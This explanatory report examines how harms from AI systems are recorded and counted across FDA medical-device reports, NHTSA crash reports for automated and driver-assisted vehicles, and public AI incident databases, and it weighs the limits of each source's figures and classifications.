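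In the first search, one model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 remaining reports, or 69 percent. Algorithm errors make up 9 percent of all 266 reports, but if none of them came from that model, they make up about 30 percent of the rest. Either figure could be quoted as the share of AI device problems that come from algorithms, depending on whether that machine's mechanical faults are included.

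In the data that Babic and colleagues collected, 319 reports concerned a system that identifies microbes and 275 concerned the glucose monitor, together 63 percent of the total. The glucose monitor accounts for half of the injuries. The average is 1.1 reports per device, but it falls to 0.4 without these two products. Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent of the reports. Their breakdown by product code contradicts this, because the four largest codes contain only 82 percent.

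A product with many reports isn't necessarily dangerous. Babic and colleagues note that its maker may be more diligent about reporting, and that nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how much the product is used. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* found matching MAUDE reports for only 52 of 903 devices. Of the 43 devices that companies recalled, 22 had neither a MAUDE report nor a European safety notice. The search may have missed some reports filed under other names.

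Many reports contain too little detail to classify. A 2024 review of 429 reports on AI devices judged 108 to be potentially related to AI and could not tell for another 148, so the share related to AI could be between 25 and 60 percent. Babic and colleagues found that the event date was missing from 32 percent of reports on AI devices, compared with 22 percent for devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30 percent, compared with 13 percent. The location of the event was missing from every report, so the reports can't be used to check whether a model performs worse in some hospitals than in others.

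### The TruDi navigation system

The best-known reports concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then owned by Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would use machine learning. According to a Reuters investigation carried in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the device's roughly three years without AI, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

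The number of reports therefore rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. The AI may have made the system less reliable, but these figures don't account for the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would hardly have changed. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report events that would otherwise have gone unreported.

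Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. The injuries include a leak of the fluid around the brain, a punctured skull base and two strokes after damage to a major artery. Someone told the FDA about these events and connected them with the device, but the reports don't establish that the displayed position was wrong in each case, or that AI made it wrong. Acclarent advertised the AI as a way to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chose. Tracking an instrument is a different task, which the system presumably performed before it had AI. An error in the displayed position could come from the sensors, the setup, ordinary code or the learned model.

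A recall provides separate evidence that the display could be wrong. Acclarent began it in September 2023 because the position of a curette, a scraping instrument, on the screen differed from its true position. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and does not mention AI. The recall covered 141 units and two models of curette, so the fault may not explain the injuries in operations with other instruments.

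The two stroke patients are suing in Texas and allege that the AI contributed to their injuries. One also claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the claims, and a court order restricts access to much of the supporting material. According to the suits, the same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases alone cannot separate the device's effect from the surgeon's use of it.

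Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that TruDi was in use during an operation in which something went wrong. It sees "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the injuries and either the system or its AI. Integra thus treats all the reports as if they met only the in-use test, although some allege a specific error in the displayed position. Integra is right that the reports don't show what the AI did. The system's logs might show this if they recorded the software version and the displayed position during each operation.

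The public AI Incident Database (2026) also has an entry for one of the strokes. Its editors created the entry in March 2026, seven weeks after the Reuters story and almost four years after the operation.

The same investigation found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them (8 percent) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. One was a complaint that a program for prenatal ultrasound labelled fetal structures as the wrong body parts. It did not mention anyone being harmed, and the manufacturer said the report did not indicate a safety issue.

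### The database that is replacing MAUDE

On 11 March 2026, as RAPS reported, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform for reports on everything it regulates. The FDA announced that AEMS would replace MAUDE in May and publish reports in real time. In *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring*, consultants Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026) still expected the change by the end of May. The FDA describes AEMS as a system it "is implementing" for devices and other products, so it is unclear whether the switch is complete.

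The new system, AEMS, could make searching easier than it is in MAUDE, where the search page covers only the past ten years and returns at most 500 records at a time. But the announcement mentions no new questions about AI, so the reports may remain as incomplete as before, even if AEMS makes them available faster.

Another change could make AI devices harder to find. *CDRH New* (2026), FDA's list of device updates, includes a 16 September notice about exempting radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from premarket notification, the 510(k) process. Researchers use 510(k) records to identify AI devices and match them to reports. If new tumour detection programs are exempt, they will have no 510(k) number, and researchers will need another way to identify them.

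### Should the form ask about AI?

Babic and colleagues want more complete and standardised reports, with better information about the context in which a device was used. They also raise the possibility of moving to a different regulatory system. The simplest change to the report form would be to add a box for whether the device uses AI. A more ambitious change would be to add a field for whether the AI caused the event.

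The objection to the second field is that the person reporting often can't know whether AI was the cause. According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to the way data was displayed, and had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some of the incidents. With a field for AI as the cause, the original reporters might have recorded 16 algorithm failures and the manufacturer one. Medtronic had the data needed to decide, but it also had an interest in the answer and declined to explain fully what went wrong in each incident.

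This is a good argument against asking hospitals to name the cause, but the FDA could still ask them for facts they can observe. The hospital in the mammogram case could supply the software version, the unmarked scan, the later biopsy result, the patient's age and whether the radiologist saw the program's output before deciding, all without judging whether the algorithm failed. The FDA could fill in the AI box itself from the product's identifier if it kept a complete list of AI devices, but it says its current list isn't comprehensive.

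Better forms would still not reveal that the program's miss rate had risen from 20 tumours a year to 30, because calculating the rate also requires counting the tumours it found. Hospitals would have to monitor the device continuously. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that ECRI, a nonprofit, is looking for US hospitals to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices after they come into use. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, advised hospitals that buy AI devices to agree on how to spot failures and who may withdraw a device from use. For the mammogram program, a hospital could compare unmarked scans with later diagnoses. It might take two years or more to notice the change, because the diagnoses come late and the number of misses varies by chance, but several hospitals could notice it sooner by pooling their results.

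## Crash reports for automated and driver-assisted vehicles

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021, is the clearest example of the in-use test. It names 106 manufacturers and operators, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The order does not require drivers or other companies to report crashes.

### Two kinds of automation and two sets of thresholds

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) separates automated driving systems from Level 2 driver assistance. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's driverless taxis, can do all of the driving for a sustained period, even if only in certain places or conditions. A prototype counts even with a safety driver on board. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver has to stay fully engaged.

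For both kinds, the system must have been in use during the crash or the 30 seconds before it, and a failed attempt to switch it on counts too. The crash must also have happened on a public road and passed one of these thresholds:

| What happened | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
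| A vehicle had to be towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Damage probably above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The injured person or deployed air bag can be in any vehicle involved. The reporting deadline runs from the day the company has notice of the crash. Notice can come from the car's own data, a news story, a complaint or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it has not verified the facts. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

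### A rear-end collision at a red light

Suppose a pickup truck rear-ends a driverless taxi waiting at a red light. Nobody is hurt, but replacing the taxi's bumper and a sensor costs $3,000. The taxi's operator must report the crash by the 15th of the next month, or within five days if the pickup's air bag goes off. This duty applies even if the operator can prove that the pickup driver was at fault.

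Many of the reported crashes resemble this one. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents an analysis by NHTSA staff of 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. The automated vehicle was the one struck in 97 percent of 446 rear-end crashes. In another 191 crashes, another vehicle backed into it. The automated vehicle was stationary in about 60 percent of all crashes with the system engaged.

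The 30-second window also includes crashes in which a person was driving. For *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of 977 incidents and found that the automation was not engaged in the lead-up to 107. After removing these and other ineligible incidents, they judged that the automated vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor in 77 of the remaining 736 (10 percent). On that reading, the in-use test counts about ten times as many crashes as a test of whether the automated vehicle was the main contributor.

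But the software can contribute to a crash even when the car is hit from behind. If the taxi had braked hard for a plastic bag a second before the pickup hit it, most people would say the taxi contributed. NHTSA's definition of a crash allows for this kind of contribution, and even covers a car that touched nothing if someone alleges that its braking or steering contributed to another vehicle's collision. Readers would have to learn why the car braked from the report's narrative, which the company writes.

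The company's wording can influence which vehicle readers think struck the other. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to code the narratives, then checked the results against the form's other fields. In 26 crashes, the recorded areas of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one. The model, given only the narrative and the company's name, coded seven of them that way. Human readers may do better, but the 10 percent in the IIHS study could still be too low for the same reason.

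### What changed in 2025 and what NHTSA proposed in 2026

Before 16 June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact involving an automated car. The amendment that took effect that day introduced the $1,000 threshold, replaced the one-day deadline for the most serious crashes with the five-day deadline, and removed towing as a reason to report a crash involving a Level 2 car. Only one company now has to report each crash unless another has different information, and companies no longer file updates or monthly reports when they have nothing new to add.

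If the pickup had only scratched the taxi's bumper, the operator would have had to report it in May 2025 but not in July, whereas it would have had to report the taxi rolling backwards and scratching the pickup in both months. The number of reported minor crashes should therefore fall after the change, and the share in which the automated car hit the other vehicle should rise, even if the cars drive exactly as before.

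In May 2026, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the data collection for three more years and proposed no further changes to the order. The agency had received fourteen comments by then, most of them supportive. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

In its comment, the carmakers' association (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2026) asked NHTSA to end Level 2 reporting, exclude minor damage and shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, which it described as the European standard. It argued mainly that reporting was a burden. Level 2 steering assistance was available in roughly half of new vehicles by model year 2025, and a manufacturer has to check every crash it hears about to see whether the order applies. Under a separate reporting programme, carmakers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022.

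NHTSA kept the 30-second window to allow for the handover between car and driver and for confusion about which is in control. A five-second window would exclude a crash in which the driver took over from a Level 2 system ten seconds before hitting a barrier, even though the driver may still have been recovering from a situation the system created.

The case for keeping Level 2 reports is strong because they have led to investigations. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which needs an attentive driver despite its name. According to the file, reports made under the order prompted the investigation, which covers an estimated 2.4 million cars. The association suggests NHTSA could rely on owners' complaints and other existing reports instead, but an owner may not know that the system failed to warn of poor visibility.

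Consumer Reports (2026) supported the renewal but wanted stricter rules. It objected that companies can withhold parts of the narrative and that a manufacturer can avoid reporting by not collecting crash data. It proposed requiring any company technically able to monitor its vehicles to find and report their crashes. NHTSA correctly replied that "notice" already covers information from any source, but this doesn't answer the objection about not collecting data, because a company still has no duty to look for crashes.

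### Who finds out about a crash

According to NHTSA, companies most often cite data sent by the vehicle as the source of their crash reports. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data will therefore learn of more crashes and file more reports than one that waits for customers to call. NHTSA concluded that the crash report data "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another."

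If the car at the red light were a private one using Level 2 assistance and the pickup's air bag went off, the car's manufacturer would have to report the crash once it knew of it. Many Level 2 cars can't send the manufacturer the necessary data, so it may have to rely on the owner to get in touch and mention that the system was on, which an owner who was hit from behind has little reason to do.

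Manufacturers can take weeks to learn of even a fatal crash. A federal investigation cited by Consumer Reports found that Ford learned of a fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when the investigators contacted it. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed that programme to transmit crash data.

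Even cars that report crashes automatically may fail to report the worst ones. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla receives no data if the impact destroys the equipment that sends it, which has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Unequal telemetry therefore distorts comparisons between manufacturers, and probably also makes a single manufacturer's crashes look milder than they were.

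### From filings to crashes

Jang combined NHTSA's files on automated driving up to August 2026 and worked out how many separate crashes they describe.

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| All filings | 3,773 |
| Latest version of each report | 3,336 |
| Automated system confirmed as engaged | 3,253 |
| On a public road | 3,031 |
| Separate incidents | 2,668 |
| After removing incidents that the narrative shows to be ineligible | 2,450 |

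There are over 50% more filings than crashes. Much of the duplication comes from the older rules, which required both General Motors and Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned, to report each Cruise crash. Waymo and the contractor that supplied its test drivers also both filed reports on the same crashes.

NHTSA expects about 3,700 initial reports a year for Level 2 systems, which it says is consistent with what it has received under the new rules. It expects 5,425 a year for automated driving. The automated driving estimate looks high, since Jang found only 1,622 eligible crashes in the 20 months from January 2025 to August 2026.

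NHTSA says that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes classified Level 2 systems as automated driving and vice versa, and that it is working with them to correct this. A third file holds crashes for which the company did not say which kind of system was engaged. Even if every crash were classified correctly, the two main totals would not be comparable, because a towed car or a $3,000 repair is enough to make a crash reportable only for automated driving.

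The towing rule is a weaker test of severity for robotaxi crashes than for ordinary ones, because operators also tow a car that has a broken sensor and can no longer drive itself. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Damage alone can't explain this difference, since the automated car is usually stationary.

#### Withheld details

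A company can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. These are some of the most useful for working out whether the software was at fault. Nearly all the narratives in the IIHS study had something removed, and some were blank. In its comment to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked why companies remove even road names, which other federal crash databases include. It also complained that "minor damage" seemed to mean a scratched bumper in some reports and a broken rear windshield in others.

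The records of the most serious crashes are also heavily edited. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) report on three deadly crashes that an ongoing investigation had identified in the filings, and question how much the public can learn from such records.

#### Missing mileage

The crashes from 2025 and the first eight months of 2026 make up about two-thirds of Jang's total. The cars could have got worse, or there could have been many more of them. Companies don't have to report mileage, but Waymo publishes its own. It had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2024, and 170.7 million by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Its cars drove about 120 million miles in 2025, more than twice as many as in all previous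 years combined, so a steep rise in crashes is to be expected.

IIHS wants every operator to report its monthly mileage by location. NHTSA declined to require this, saying it can ask for mileage when it investigates. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

### Waymo's crashes per mile

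A fair comparison with human drivers must account for the crashes that people don't report. Waymo has had to report even crashes that caused only scratches. Teoh and colleagues cite a federal estimate that more than half of US crashes in 2019 were not reported to police, including about a third of those with injuries.

Waymo's own researchers have published peer-reviewed comparisons that correct the human side:

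estimated human crashes = crashes reported to police ÷ (1 − share not reported)

If police recorded 200 injury crashes and a third of all injury crashes went unreported, the estimated total is 300. If Waymo's cars were in 60 over the same distance, their rate would be 80 percent lower with this correction and 70 percent lower without it. The correction therefore favours Waymo, and the result depends partly on how accurate the estimate of unreported crashes is. A study of 7.1 million miles found 80 percent fewer crashes with reported injuries and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. Jang reports that a second study, which extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles, found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

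Teoh and colleagues made the opposite correction by reducing the robotaxi crash count. Three researchers judged from each crash narrative whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its doors. At least two had to agree. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes. They kept all 64 and compared the result with police records from the same urban areas for 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways.

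| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Without the screening, all 372 crashes would count, and Waymo's rate would be about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. The conclusion that Waymo's rate is lower is still fairly safe, because about 203 of the 372 crashes would have to be police-reportable to match the human rate, more than three times as many as the researchers counted. Police involvement appeared in 16 percent of the reports the researchers had marked "no". If that share holds for Waymo and those crashes are added to the count, Waymo's rate would still be about 44 percent lower than the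 human rate.

Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, but about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in how often crashes of automated and human-driven cars cause injuries.

The study covers too few miles to show much about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but at the human rate there would have been only about one over that distance.

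Critics also object to using the average human driver as the benchmark. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) calls that standard too low, and suggests that the differences between cities may reflect inconsistent judgments about which crashes are reportable. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average driver doesn't make a car safe, since the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with newer human-driven cars that have modern safety features, which raises the standard for the vehicle but not for the driver. Waymo still had 86 percent fewer claims for property damage and 90 percent fewer for injuries.

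A better objection is that Waymo's driving differed from the human driving it was compared with. Roads with limits of 25 mph or less accounted for 48 percent of Waymo's crashes but only 8 percent of the human ones, and the human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate. Mileage by speed limit isn't available for either group, so nobody can fully correct for this. Waymo probably does crash less often than people driving the same streets, but the exact figure of 68 percent is less certain and can't be applied to other companies.

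Jang compares the kinds of crashes that driverless and human-driven vehicles have, which doesn't require mileage data and so allows every operator to be included. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones. The comparison can't show which group crashes more often.

### Late and incomplete reports

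#### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise filed a report within a day and another after ten days, as the rules then required, but neither included the dragging, according to Products Liability Law Reporter. Cruise disclosed it in an updated report the following month.

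The early reports would have added the crash to the count correctly, but they left out the part that most concerned the software, because a human driver might also have been unable to avoid someone thrown in front of the car. Cruise maintained that it had reviewed the incident reasonably and in good faith. It agreed to pay $1.5 million, file regular reports on its operations and meet with NHTSA every quarter (Transport Topics, *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*, 2024).

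NHTSA was also already using other sources. When it opened an investigation in 2023 into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it had received two relevant reports under the order and had found two more incidents in videos on public websites. The order doesn't cover near misses, so Cruise may not have been required to report those two.

#### Tesla

In August 2025, NHTSA announced an audit of Tesla because the company had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, 2025). Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

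Whether Tesla violated the order depends on when it had notice of each crash, not when the crash happened. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent that October, lists more than 100 reports and asks for the date Tesla first heard about each crash. It also asks about system outages and faulty communication equipment in the cars. The letter does not find that Tesla violated the order.

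One question in the letter is about a crash that killed four people and that Tesla had not reported. According to a news headline quoted in the letter, Tesla blamed a drunk driver. Under the in-use test, Tesla would still have had to report the crash if Autopilot had been engaged in the 30 seconds before it and Tesla had notice of it.

NHTSA could spot the late reports because Tesla eventually filed them and gave the date of each crash. A crash that a company never reports doesn't appear in these filings, so NHTSA also checks police reports, news stories and owners' complaints for unreported crashes.

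## AI incident databases compiled from news reports

NHTSA uses news stories to find crashes that companies have not reported. The public AI incident databases rely on news stories for most of their entries, because no one is required to report to them. The table compares the four main collections. AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies".

| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
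|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Actual or potential harm | Harm (an incident) or plausible future harm (a hazard) | Whatever the AIID includes |
| Who selects entries | Editors, from public submissions | Editors, partly from public submissions | News-monitoring software | AIID editors |
| Who labels cause and harm | Expert annotators and software | Editors | Software | Language models |
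| Size | About 1,600 incidents | Entry numbers had passed 1,700 by January 2025 | More than 6,000 incidents | About 1,600 incidents |

### From news story to entry

Sean McGregor began building the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018, and it opened in 2020. Its editors attach each news report to one incident, which can have dozens of reports. If a new event has the same causes, harms and AI system as an existing incident, it can become a "variant" of that incident, so a fault that recurs 50 times may add only one to the total. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, about four reports per incident. The figure of 1,600 comes from the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* page.

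AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that has become publicly known and has caused or could cause harm. The definition does not mention AI, and the repository's name includes algorithms and automation, so an incident involving a program that only follows fixed rules could qualify. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) objects to three of the repository's entries, which concern smog from gas turbines at a data centre of the AI company xAI, industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre, and a lawsuit over copyrighted training data.

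The objection to the waste is reasonable, but the lawsuit is a poor example because the OECD's definition of an AI incident covers the development of AI systems and breaches of laws that protect intellectual property, though the paper suggests the lawsuit may not fit. The smog is also debatable, because the definition includes indirect harm to the environment.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor opened in 2023 and works with much less human involvement. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) describes how a commercial service, Event Registry, monitors news worldwide, and machine-learning software groups the stories into incidents and classifies the harms. An event counts as an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment, and as a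 hazard if it could plausibly lead to such harm. Each entry now includes a machine-written paragraph that explains the choice.

Both the grouping and the labels can be wrong. Three entries from May 2025 appear to describe the same footage of a humanoid robot thrashing in a Chinese factory. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) counts danger to the workers as injury or harm. OECD's *Malfunctioning AI Robots Pose Immediate Safety and Future Employment Risks* (2025) calls the event an incident because the malfunction "directly led to potential harm", which is closer to the OECD's description of a hazard. OECD's *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* (2025) mentions damage to property, which would make the event an incident. One malfunction may therefore have added three incidents to the total, two of them for doubtful reasons.

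The damaged property can be the robot itself. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) counts damage to robots that crashed into barriers and broke at the waist. By that reasoning, a robot vacuum driving down the stairs and cracking its casing would also be an AI incident.

The MIT tracker runs the AIID's reports through a language-model pipeline built by the company Arcola AI. It inherits the AIID's definition and grouping, along with any mistakes in them. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes the work as a proof of concept.

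In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. They used a language model to remove OECD events that involved no actual harm or no contribution from AI, then merged records of the same event. That left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of them, and the other 6,129 came from the OECD monitor alone. Pooling the three therefore yields mostly events that news-scanning software picked out.

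### Three ways to classify a cause or a harm

The AIID hosts three classification schemes. The first, GMF ("goals, methods and failures"), comes from the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the database, and deals with why a system failed. An annotator records what the system was for, such as recognising faces, then the technology it used, such as a particular kind of neural network, and finally the technical failure, such as biased data. The annotator marks a label "known" if the reports establish it and "potential" if an expert inferred it.

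The second scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classifies harm. It separates tangible harm, which means observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, an event must have four elements to qualify as an AI harm: someone or something harmed, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. This is stricter than the AIID's definition, which requires only that an AI system be implicated.

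The MIT scheme classifies incidents by cause and by harm. For cause, it records whether a human, an AI system or something else was mainly responsible, whether the outcome arose before or after deployment, and whether it was intentional, meaning an expected result of pursuing a goal. For harm, it sorts incidents into seven domains, such as misinformation or discrimination, and 24 narrower subdomains.

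### One factory death under all three schemes

In June 2015, a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Baunatal, Germany, grabbed a 22-year-old contractor who was helping to set it up and crushed him against a metal plate. A company spokesman said initial conclusions pointed to human error, not a problem with the robot, according to Fox Business' *Robot grabs worker, causing fatal injuries at Volkswagen plant in Germany*. Volkswagen had an interest in that conclusion, and prosecutors were still considering charges.

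The AI Incident Database lists the death as *Incident 24*, with 27 news reports. The entry marks all three schemes as applied but shows no GMF labels, so the GMF row below gives the labels that the news reports would support.

| Scheme | Labels |
|---|---|
| GMF | Known goal: handling car parts. Known AI technology: none. Known technical failure: none |
| CSET | A death, classed as an accident, with a note that "no AI linked to the robot" |
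| MIT | Main cause: AI. Unintentional, before deployment. Subdomain: lack of capability or robustness |

The CSET annotators found no AI in this accident, but the software that applied the MIT scheme labelled AI as the main cause. "Before deployment" is a sensible label because the contractor was still installing the robot, but "AI" is probably wrong. The scheme records which entity is presented as the main cause, and most of the headlines were versions of "robot kills worker". Those headlines identify the object that physically harmed the man, as the contact test would. The software appears to have taken them to mean that AI caused the accident.

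The entry remains in the database despite the CSET note, and its summary still includes the allegation that Volkswagen "developed and deployed an AI system". Its main date, July 2014, is also almost a year too early, apparently because one news story has that year. The CSET fields give 29 June 2015. A chart of incidents by year that used the main date would put this death in 2014.

### How many entries have labels, and how well annotators agree

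Sidhu and colleagues found that none of the schemes covers the whole AIID. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports CSET labels for 214 incidents, about 30 percent of the 721 in the database that August. The AIID's site shows MIT intent labels for 988 incidents, of which 560 are unintentional, 416 intentional and 12 other. The MIT tracker has classified the full collection, but those labels are on its own website. Krawczyk and colleagues found that basic fields such as the title, date and alleged deployer are almost always filled in, but most entries have no labels for cause or harm.

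According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, and their classifications then go through peer review and random quality checks. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that measured agreement more directly, in which two expert reviewers separately classified the same ten incidents. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act. Both reviewers had the same reports and instructions, so their disagreements came only from differences in judgment.

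After the reviewers resolved their disagreements, the researchers compared eight language models' answers with the agreed ones. On severity, cause and domain, several models matched the agreed answers at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. Four of the eight did worse than chance on the AI Act's risk levels until the researchers rewrote the instructions. With the new wording, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement with each other on all five measures.

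The result is encouraging for large-scale classification, but the comparison favors the models. The answers reviewers agreed on contain fewer individual mistakes than one reviewer's first attempt, so they are easier to match. The researchers also tested the models on the same ten incidents they had used to refine the instructions. They plan a larger study with a separate set of incidents.

Allmendinger and colleagues report much better agreement. Their main language model scored 0.92 on a similar scale when compared with a human coder on 100 incidents. Their written rules require a supporting quotation for every label, and the model must answer "unknown" if it can't find one, which may explain part of the improvement. In both studies, however, the people and the models read the same news reports, so they could agree on every label and still be wrong about what the AI system did.

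### What the collections contain

Physical accidents are a small part of these databases. According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Incident timeline*, about half of the incidents reported in the AIID now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. In the pooled set of 9,001, 43 percent are classified under misuse by malicious actors and 13 percent under AI system safety and failures.

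#### Workers

Ledford searched two of the databases on 1 August 2024 for harm to workers. The OECD monitor's field for affected groups listed workers in 600 US incidents since the start of 2023, covered by 6,744 news reports. The monitor marked 35 percent of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25 percent of all its incidents. The share was 70 percent in arts and entertainment. Much of the monitor's data on workers therefore reflects concern about what AI may do to jobs.

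The AIID had no such field. Ledford downloaded the whole database and searched the news reports for terms such as "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death". The search found 126 incidents, but after reading them Ledford judged that fewer than half (57) concerned AI's effects on workers. All six incidents found with "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 found with "compensation" were.

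The gap between the OECD monitor's 600 incidents and Ledford's 57 comes mostly from how incidents were collected and classified, not from how often AI harms workers. The monitor collects far more stories and uses software to classify whom they affect, while Ledford read the AIID incidents and excluded speculation. Removing future threats from the OECD count still leaves about 390 incidents, even though that search covered only one country and 19 months. Ledford also found that articles about the same incident presented it differently, so whether an event looked like a workplace problem depended partly on which reporter had covered it.

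#### Company disclosures

Companies could in principle fill some of the gaps in news coverage, because those registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system involved in an incident. For the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after the event, they looked for any mention of the same type of risk, using MIT's 24 subdomains.

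| | Risk type in the next filing | Not in the next filing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk type disclosed before the incident | 845 | 7 |
| Not disclosed before the incident | 99 | 950 |

For half of the incidents, the company did not mention that type of risk in its filings either before or after the incident. Filings covered 67 percent of system failures but only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves.

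The study counted half of the incidents as covered by earlier risk disclosures, but this overstates what investors learned because it accepted broad warnings as matches. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot made things up in long conversations, the study counted the incident as covered because an earlier filing had warned that "AI algorithms may be flawed". Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93 percent of its incidents, while Amazon had done so before 8 of its 150. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

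A company that omits a risk from its securities filings has not necessarily broken the law. An injury can be serious for the people involved but too small to matter to investors in a company of Amazon's size, so securities filings are a poor substitute for an accident record, whatever the companies intend.
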